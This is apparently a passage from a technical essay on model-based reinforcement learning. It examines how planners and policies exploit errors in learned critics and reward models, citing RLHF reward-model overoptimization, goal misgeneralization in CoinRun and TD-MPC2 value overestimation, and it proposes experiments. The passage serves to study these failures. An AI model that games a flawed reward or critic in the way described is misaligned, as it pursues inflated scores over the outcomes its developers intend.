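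To find the source of an error, an experimenter can save the simulator's state, carry out the plan, and apply the critic to the resulting state. The world model's share of the error is the critic's output for the real final state minus its output for the predicted one. The critic's share is the actual future cost minus the critic's output for the real final state. For example, if the critic outputs 3 for the predicted final state and 9 for the real one, and the actual future cost is 10, the world model accounts for 6 points of the 7-point underestimate and the critic for 1. The experimenter has to let the same planner continue after the plan ends, because the future cost depends on what the agent does next.

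Liu and colleagues made the first of these two comparisons with latent distance instead of a critic, so their result isolates the world model's error well. *PhyLatent* (2026) uses the same comparison to examine three failed cube-moving decisions. Neither study had a trained critic, so they could not measure a critic's share of the error.

The split is limited because the planner chose the plan using both sources of error. A plan that exploits the world model may end in an ordinary state that the critic rates correctly, even if the critic has serious errors that the search would have found next. Replacing one component with an exact version and searching again therefore also helps. If harder search still produces worse plans with the true simulator and the learned critic, the critic is the likely cause. If it does so with the learned world model and the true long-run cost, the world model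 is the likely cause.

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) replaces both the learned model with the simulator and latent-state similarity with the distance between physical positions, so any improvement could come from either change. Hamrick and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with MuZero, keeping its learned values while giving the search the true simulator. Sommer and Schilling changed only the scoring function, so their comparison shows whether the critic beats latent distance inside a given world model, but not how wrong the critic is. Destrade and colleagues changed the encoder, which affects both the cost and the predictions. Younger measured the total error without breaking it down.

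The two-room task would suit the missing experiment. The wall positions are available from the simulator, so a shortest-path calculation could give the true number of steps from any position to the goal, which is what the critic is meant to predict. Running CEM for 1, 5, 30 and 100 rounds and encoding the states that its plans actually reach would show how each part of the error grows with the number of rounds.

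## Whether separating the critic from the actor changes the error

LeCun's agent has one module that chooses actions and another that predicts their cost. How much, if at all, this separation limits overoptimization of the critic depends on what "separate" means. The two modules can be different networks. The critic can also keep learning from true costs while the actor changes. It can estimate the returns of a policy other than the one acting, as in some planning agents. A designer can also add a second critic to check the first. Most of the evidence comes from agents whose critics predict long-run cost, but some of the best measurements are on reward models.

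### Different networks

Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization in RLHF, where the scorer and the actor are different networks. Rafailov and colleagues also saw it in DPO, where a single network serves as both. A planner needs only the critic's outputs, so if the critic underestimates a bad plan's cost, a search can find that plan whether or not the critic shares layers with the actor. Separate weights can therefore affect the error only by changing what the critic learns.

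They do change that. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, compared shared and separate networks in 16 procedurally generated video games. They used PPO and two related algorithms. (PPO, or proximal policy optimization, improves a policy in small steps from its own recent experience, and uses a critic to judge whether an action turned out better than expected.) With PPO, giving the actor and the critic their own image-processing layers changed the information in those layers as follows, relative to shared layers:

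| Information in the layers | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
| The return still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one observation to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

These changes mostly fit what each network has to do. Garcin and colleagues give the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The actor only has to decide whether to accept or reject the current part. The critic has to predict all the reward to come, so it needs to know how many parts are left, which varies between levels. An actor given only the information the critic needs couldn't choose correctly.

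Agents with separate networks also performed better, even against shared networks with four times as many parameters. For a planner, though, the critic's extra information about training levels is a warning. A critic that recognizes a level can predict returns partly from memory, and such predictions should be less reliable on a level it has never seen. (Garcin and colleagues prove a link between this kind of information and poor generalization, but only for the actor.)

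Giving the actor and critic separate weights doesn't isolate them completely. When the researchers changed only the critic's training, by adding an objective that makes its layers reflect differences in value, the actor's layers often changed in the same direction. In PPO, the cause seems to have been the data. The critic's predictions affect which actions PPO reinforces, and the actor had moved towards states that contained more of the information the critic was learning to extract, without getting better at extracting it. The critic's influence on the actor generally made the agents perform worse.

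An actor and its critic can also misjudge the same situation in different ways. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game. In training, the coin was always against a wall at the right end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere in testing, the actor generally ignored it and ran to the end. The critic gave much higher values near the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its output across 950 images.

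To see whether the actor and the critic had learned the same wrong goal, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The critic's value peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. A planner searching for the highest value would presumably have stopped at the wall. So the actor didn't follow the critic's mistake, but it made its own and still missed the coin. The actor missed the coin far less often in testing when just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin.

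Both studies show that the actor and the critic can learn different things and make different errors. But they measure how networks generalize, and neither varied the amount of optimization against the critic, so they don't establish whether separate weights make those errors grow more slowly as search intensifies. The results on reward models give little reason to expect that they do.

### A critic that keeps learning

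Retraining the scorer on the actor's current behavior has a clearer benefit. The formula that Gao and colleagues derived for $k$ rounds of retraining has a simple interpretation. If $R_1(d)$ is the true gain at KL distance $d$ with a frozen reward model, the gain with $k$ rounds is

$$R_k(d) = k\,R_1(d/k)$$

Under this formula, the whole curve stretches by a factor of $k$ in both directions, so retraining delays the decline and makes the peak $k$ times as high. But the formula assumes that each new reward model is as good around the current policy as the first one was around the original policy. That assumption seems to fail fairly soon, since the gains that Wolf and colleagues measured mostly diminished after three rounds.

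A long-run critic can learn from new outcomes throughout training instead of waiting for the next round, but a strong actor can still exploit its errors. In *OGPO*, Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues (2026) train a robot policy that produces a short series of movements by refining random noise over several steps, much as an image generator does. A group of bootstrapped critics learns from everything the robot has done during training. The method, also called OGPO, adjusts the entire refinement process so that the final movements score higher. Patil and colleagues report that the policy over-exploits its critics, even though they keep training on its behavior.

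Some of the evidence from Patil and colleagues has another possible explanation. The robot loses one point for every time step until it finishes a task. On a tool-hanging task, successful attempts quickly became shorter while the success rate oscillated. On a two-armed transport task, the success rate levelled off. The researchers attribute both results to the policy trying to finish too quickly. But because each step loses a point, a policy can succeed less often and still earn a higher true return. For example, a policy might finish in 100 steps nine times out of ten and otherwise lose 400 points. It would lose 130 points on average, fewer than the 150 lost by a policy that always succeeds in 150 steps.

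In a third task, a medium-length insertion, Patil and colleagues gave the actor and the critic either exact positions or camera images, in all four combinations. Training worked when the critic received exact positions and failed when it received images, regardless of the actor's input. The critic's quality decided the outcome, and separating the actor and critic enough to give them different inputs didn't make up for a poor critic. The researchers suspect that image-based critics are less accurate and therefore easier to exploit. However, an inaccurate critic could also mislead a weak optimizer, and they didn't vary the strength of the optimization in this test.

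On the tasks with exact positions, training the policy partly to imitate its own successful attempts helped. This uses true outcomes to correct the actor without going through the critic. Another common approach is to update the critics many times for each new piece of data. Patil and colleagues report, though only anecdotally, that this didn't prevent an early drop in performance when the robot began to learn from its own experience.

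Retraining therefore seems to move the point at which optimization becomes harmful, by an amount that depends on how well the critic can learn from the new data. The benefit also depends on whether those data contain information about the actions that the critic overrates. For long-run critics, nobody has measured where optimization becomes harmful with and without retraining.

### A critic for a policy that isn't acting

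TD-MPC2 has a fast policy and a planner, like LeCun's agent. At each time step, its planner samples 512 action sequences, simulates them three steps ahead, adds the critic's value at the end, and repeats this six times. The planner decides what the agent does, so the agent's memory contains the planner's behavior. The critic, however, learns to predict the return of the fast policy $\pi$, using the target

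$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

The reward $r$ and the next state $s'$ come from real experience, but the action $\pi(s')$ comes from the policy, which TD-MPC2 trains to choose actions the critic rates highly. If the critic overrates an action in $s'$, the policy tends to choose it, which raises the target. The planner may never take that action, in which case no real outcome corrects the overestimate.

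Lin and colleagues call this problem *policy mismatch*. To measure its effects, they let the policy act without the planner for 100 episodes and compared its average discounted return with the critic's prediction at the start:

| Task | Action dimensions | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid, slide task | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid, running | 61 | 2,159% |

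An overestimate of 2,159% means that the prediction was more than 22 times the true return. The figure is probably so large partly because the policy earns very little by itself. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) reports that TD-MPC2 scored 136 on a humanoid running task with its planner and 8 without it. Lin and colleagues measured the error against the return of the policy alone, so the overestimate may be much smaller relative to what the whole agent achieves with its planner.

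Their explanation is that the error builds up from one round of training to the next. Let $\delta_k$ be the largest difference, over all states, between the planner's return and the policy's return in round $k$. Let $\varepsilon_k$ be the critic's largest error about the policy. Their accumulation theorem states that

$$\delta_k \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma^H}\left[2C + \varepsilon_p + (1+\gamma^H)\,\delta_{k-1} + \frac{2\gamma(1+\gamma^{H-1})}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_{k-1}\right]$$

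where $H$ is the number of steps the planner simulates, and $C$ and $\varepsilon_p$ allow for errors in the world model and the search. A larger critic error in one round permits a larger gap between the planner and the policy in the next. Lin and colleagues argue that as the gap widens, the planner's data contain fewer of the actions the policy would choose, so the critic's errors about the policy last longer.

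The theorem is consistent with this spiral but doesn't prove that it happens. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 3$, the bound multiplies the previous gap by about 66 and the previous critic error by about 13,200, so it soon exceeds the largest possible gap. Lin and colleagues also prove that a difference in return implies a difference in behavior, but this result is weak too. At $\gamma = 0.99$, even the largest possible difference in return implies only that the two policies differ by a total variation distance of at least 0.005 in some state.

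Lin and colleagues' experiments are more convincing. On the humanoid running task, they compared planning one step ahead with planning three. Over two million training steps, the critic's error grew almost linearly in the one-step version. In the three-step version, it grew faster at first and then slowed, and that agent earned more reward by the end. TD-MPC2 retrained its critic on new experience throughout, so fresh data didn't remove the error.

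Their remedy takes fewer than ten lines of code. It trains the policy to maximize

$$E_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a|s) + \beta \log \mu(a|s)\big]$$

where $\mu$ is the planner's distribution over actions, which the agent stores in its memory. The $\alpha$ term keeps the policy's choices varied, and the $\beta$ term pulls them towards what the planner did. The critic's targets then involve actions more like the ones the agent really took. The planner remains free to search. (The planning agent LOOP did the reverse and held its planner close to its policy. Lin and colleagues argue that this limits exploration.)

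The constraint greatly reduced the overestimation on all four tasks. Across 13 humanoid tasks, the new agent's average return at the end of training was more than double that of TD-MPC2. Across seven other tasks with dogs and simpler humanoids, the average improvement was slight and came mostly from the dogs. On the 13 humanoid tasks, TD-MPC2 made exaggerated movements that Lin and colleagues connect with its inflated values, while the new agent moved more cautiously.

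They also tried a version in which the policy imitated the planner and ignored the critic. It did nearly as well on the two tasks they tested. This suggests that much of the damage came from training the policy to maximize the critic without carrying out the actions it chose. LeCun's fast policy also imitates the planner, and the simplest training rule for his critic uses costs the agent actually incurred. His agent should therefore avoid this form of mismatch, although its critic could still lag behind a planner that keeps improving.

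When Spieler and Behnke repeated the measurement on a running-dog task, TD-MPC2's critic overestimated returns early in training, by less than Lin and colleagues had found, but underestimated them by the end. The errors were smaller in BMPC, a variant of TD-MPC2 whose policy imitates the planner. On a set of eight tasks that included this one, BMPC's policy scored almost as well alone as with the planner (706 against 711), whereas TD-MPC2's policy scored much worse alone (367 against 657). The agent with the smaller mismatch between policy and planner therefore also had the more accurate critic, which supports Lin and colleagues' explanation.

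Data from a planner can also reduce a critic's error. Spieler and Behnke used critics from two TD-MPC2 agents to predict the returns of BMPC's stronger policy on the dog task. The critic from the agent trained without a planner predicted roughly the same low value for every episode. The critic from the agent trained with the usual sampling planner also made predictions that were too low, but much closer to the real returns. Spieler and Behnke attribute the difference to the planner's exploration, which exposed the critic to better states.

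This result doesn't tell us much about overoptimization, because the planner's data corrected *underestimates*, and the test contained no overrated plans.

Policy mismatch thus appears to increase optimistic error during training, at least on tasks with many joints to control. A stronger planner could make this worse by collecting data even further from what the policy would do. Lin and colleagues always gave the planner the same number of samples, so it is unclear whether mismatch also makes the error grow faster when a trained agent searches more.

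### A second critic as a check

In Van Hasselt's Double Q-learning, the second critic, $Q_B$, scores the action that the first, $Q_A$, prefers:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_B\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_A(s',a')\big)$$

If the two critics' errors are independent, the fact that $Q_A$ overrates an action doesn't make $Q_B$ any more likely to overrate it. Taking the maximum then no longer inflates the target. In 2018, Fujimoto and colleagues adapted this idea to continuous actions in an algorithm called TD3. It trains two critics and puts the lower of their values into the target, a method called clipped double Q-learning:

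$$y = r + \gamma \min\big(Q_1(s',\pi(s')),\, Q_2(s',\pi(s'))\big)$$

This can make the values too low. Underestimates do less harm than overestimates here, because the actor avoids actions with low values and seeks out actions with high ones.

Both methods depend on how independent the critics' errors are. Suppose ten actions are equally good and each critic's errors have a standard normal distribution. The first critic overrates the action it rates highest by 1.54 on average. If the two critics' errors have correlation $c$, the second critic overrates that same action by $1.54c$ on average, which is zero if the errors are independent and 1.23 if the correlation is 0.8. At a correlation of 0.8, the lower of the two critics' values still overrates the action by 1.11 on average.

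In practice, the two critics' errors may well be highly correlated. The critics usually start from different random weights but learn from the same memory, and in TD3 they also have the same targets. If the memory contains no examples of some kind of plan, both critics have to extrapolate, and they may be wrong in the same direction. Giving each critic half of the data would make their random errors more independent, but it wouldn't help with plans missing from both halves.

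Several of the failures described above happened despite multiple critics. TD-MPC2 has five critic networks, and best-of-N failed for Kim and colleagues even with ten. Bakshi and Bose also found that disagreement among reward models was not a reliable warning.

Disagreement among critics still partly tracks their error. On the dog task, Spieler and Behnke measured the rank correlation between the disagreement among five critics and the size of the value error. It was 0.68 both when the policy acted alone and with the sampling planner, but 0.46 with their own gradient planner. They suggest this is because the gradient planner stays closer to the policy's usual actions and so meets fewer unfamiliar situations. The gradient planner also subtracts a small penalty for disagreement, which may lower the correlation by steering the planner away from errors that disagreement reveals and leaving more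 of those that it doesn't.

Adding the same penalty to other planners gave mixed results. A planner that avoids disagreement can reject good plans as well as overrated ones. With TD-MPC2, the penalty lowered the average score on all three sets of tasks that Spieler and Behnke tried, and the score on a humanoid reaching task fell from 5,037 to 399. With BMPC, it raised the score on five of eight humanoid tasks but lowered the score on the reaching task from 4,125 to 2,279.

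Patil and colleagues use disagreement among critics to decide what the actor learns from. For each action, they calculate every critic's *advantage*, which is its value for that action minus its average value for a group of actions in the same state. The actor learns from the action only if all the critics' advantages have the same sign, and it then uses the one closest to zero. Advantages of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 count as 0.1, while 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1 count as zero. If one critic's values are all too high by the same amount, the subtraction cancels the error.

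This rule made training more stable, and the critics' predictions stayed closer to the real returns. It also helped robots learn from camera images, where imitating successful attempts hadn't been enough. But if every critic overrates the same action, the rule still reinforces it.

A second critic can therefore slow the growth of errors the two critics don't share. As the search optimizes harder, plans that only one critic overrates should become less of a danger, and most of the remaining optimistic error should come from mistakes both critics make. None of these studies measured the size of this shared error.

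### A critic that nothing maximizes

How the actor uses the critic may matter more than how many critics there are. In policy-gradient training, the actor increases the probability of actions that led to better results than expected, and the critic can supply the expectation, called a *baseline*. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, study this arrangement in language models that receive a single reward at the end of a task. The training signal for an action in state $s$ is

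$$\hat A = G - \hat V(s)$$

where $G$ is the real return and $\hat V(s)$ is the critic's prediction before the action. An error in $\hat V(s)$ changes the signal by the same amount for every action in that state, so it doesn't change the average update.

For example, suppose an actor chooses with equal probability between two actions, one of which returns 1 and the other 0. With an accurate baseline of 0.5, each trial pushes the actor towards the better action by 0.25, measured on its log-odds. With an absurd baseline of 10.5, the push is −4.75 after trying the better action and +5.25 after trying the worse one. The average is still 0.25. The bad critic makes learning much noisier, but the actor gains nothing by finding states that the critic overrates. (PPO limits the size of each change to the policy, so this holds only approximately in practice.)

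Pan and colleagues show how to tell when the noise outweighs the benefit. They calculate the critic's *explained variance*,

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G - \hat V)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}$$

If the critic's explained variance is negative, the critic is a worse baseline than the average return of a batch. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, explained variance stayed low for about the first 150 training steps. The EVPO method ignores the critic whenever its explained variance is zero or less. It reached a 60% success rate on Sokoban, compared with 31% for PPO, which always uses the critic, and 16% for GRPO, which never does. EVPO also beat both on the other three tasks.

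A baseline critic can still badly hurt performance. When the researchers added enough random noise to a well-trained critic's output, performance collapsed. But they attribute this to noisy updates, and their paper doesn't study overoptimization.

The actor is more exposed to the critic's errors when the training signal includes the critic's prediction for the *next* state, as in $r + \gamma \hat V(s') - \hat V(s)$. PPO often uses a mixture of such terms. The error in $\hat V(s')$ depends on where the action leads, so the actor can raise the signal by moving to overrated states. This may partly explain why the critics that Garcin and colleagues studied influenced which states their actors visited.

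LeCun's planner has to minimize its critic's prediction and can't use it only as a baseline. When the planner chooses between plans, their real costs haven't occurred yet, so it has no true return from which to subtract the prediction.

### Varying separation and search together

None of these experiments compares critics with different kinds of separation over a range of search budgets. Spieler and Behnke come closest, varying the number of proposals, the number of gradient steps and the planning horizon for trained BMPC agents on three tasks. More gradient steps or a longer horizon sometimes lowered the score, possibly because of errors in the world model. They say that more gradient steps can improve performance with TD-MPC2, whose policy is much further from its planner.

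If mismatch made a critic easier to exploit, we would expect the opposite. But TD-MPC2's policy is much weaker, so it has more to gain from any search. Spieler and Behnke also didn't measure how the optimistic error changed as they varied the search.

Patil and colleagues tried best-of-N selection with an actor that had already trained against the same critics and found only a marginal improvement, but they don't report a curve over many values of N. Liu and colleagues got better results when they separated proposing plans from judging them, but their judge wasn't a trained critic.

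A more direct test could use the two agents that Lin and colleagues trained, TD-MPC2 and the constrained version. An experimenter could freeze their critics, plan from the same states in the exact simulator with between 16 and 8,192 sampled action sequences, and have the same planner finish each episode. If the constraint makes the critic harder to exploit through search, the constrained agent's optimistic error should grow more slowly with the number of samples, and its true return should peak later or not at all. If the two agents' optimistic errors differed only by a constant, the constraint would have made the critic more accurate but no harder to exploit.
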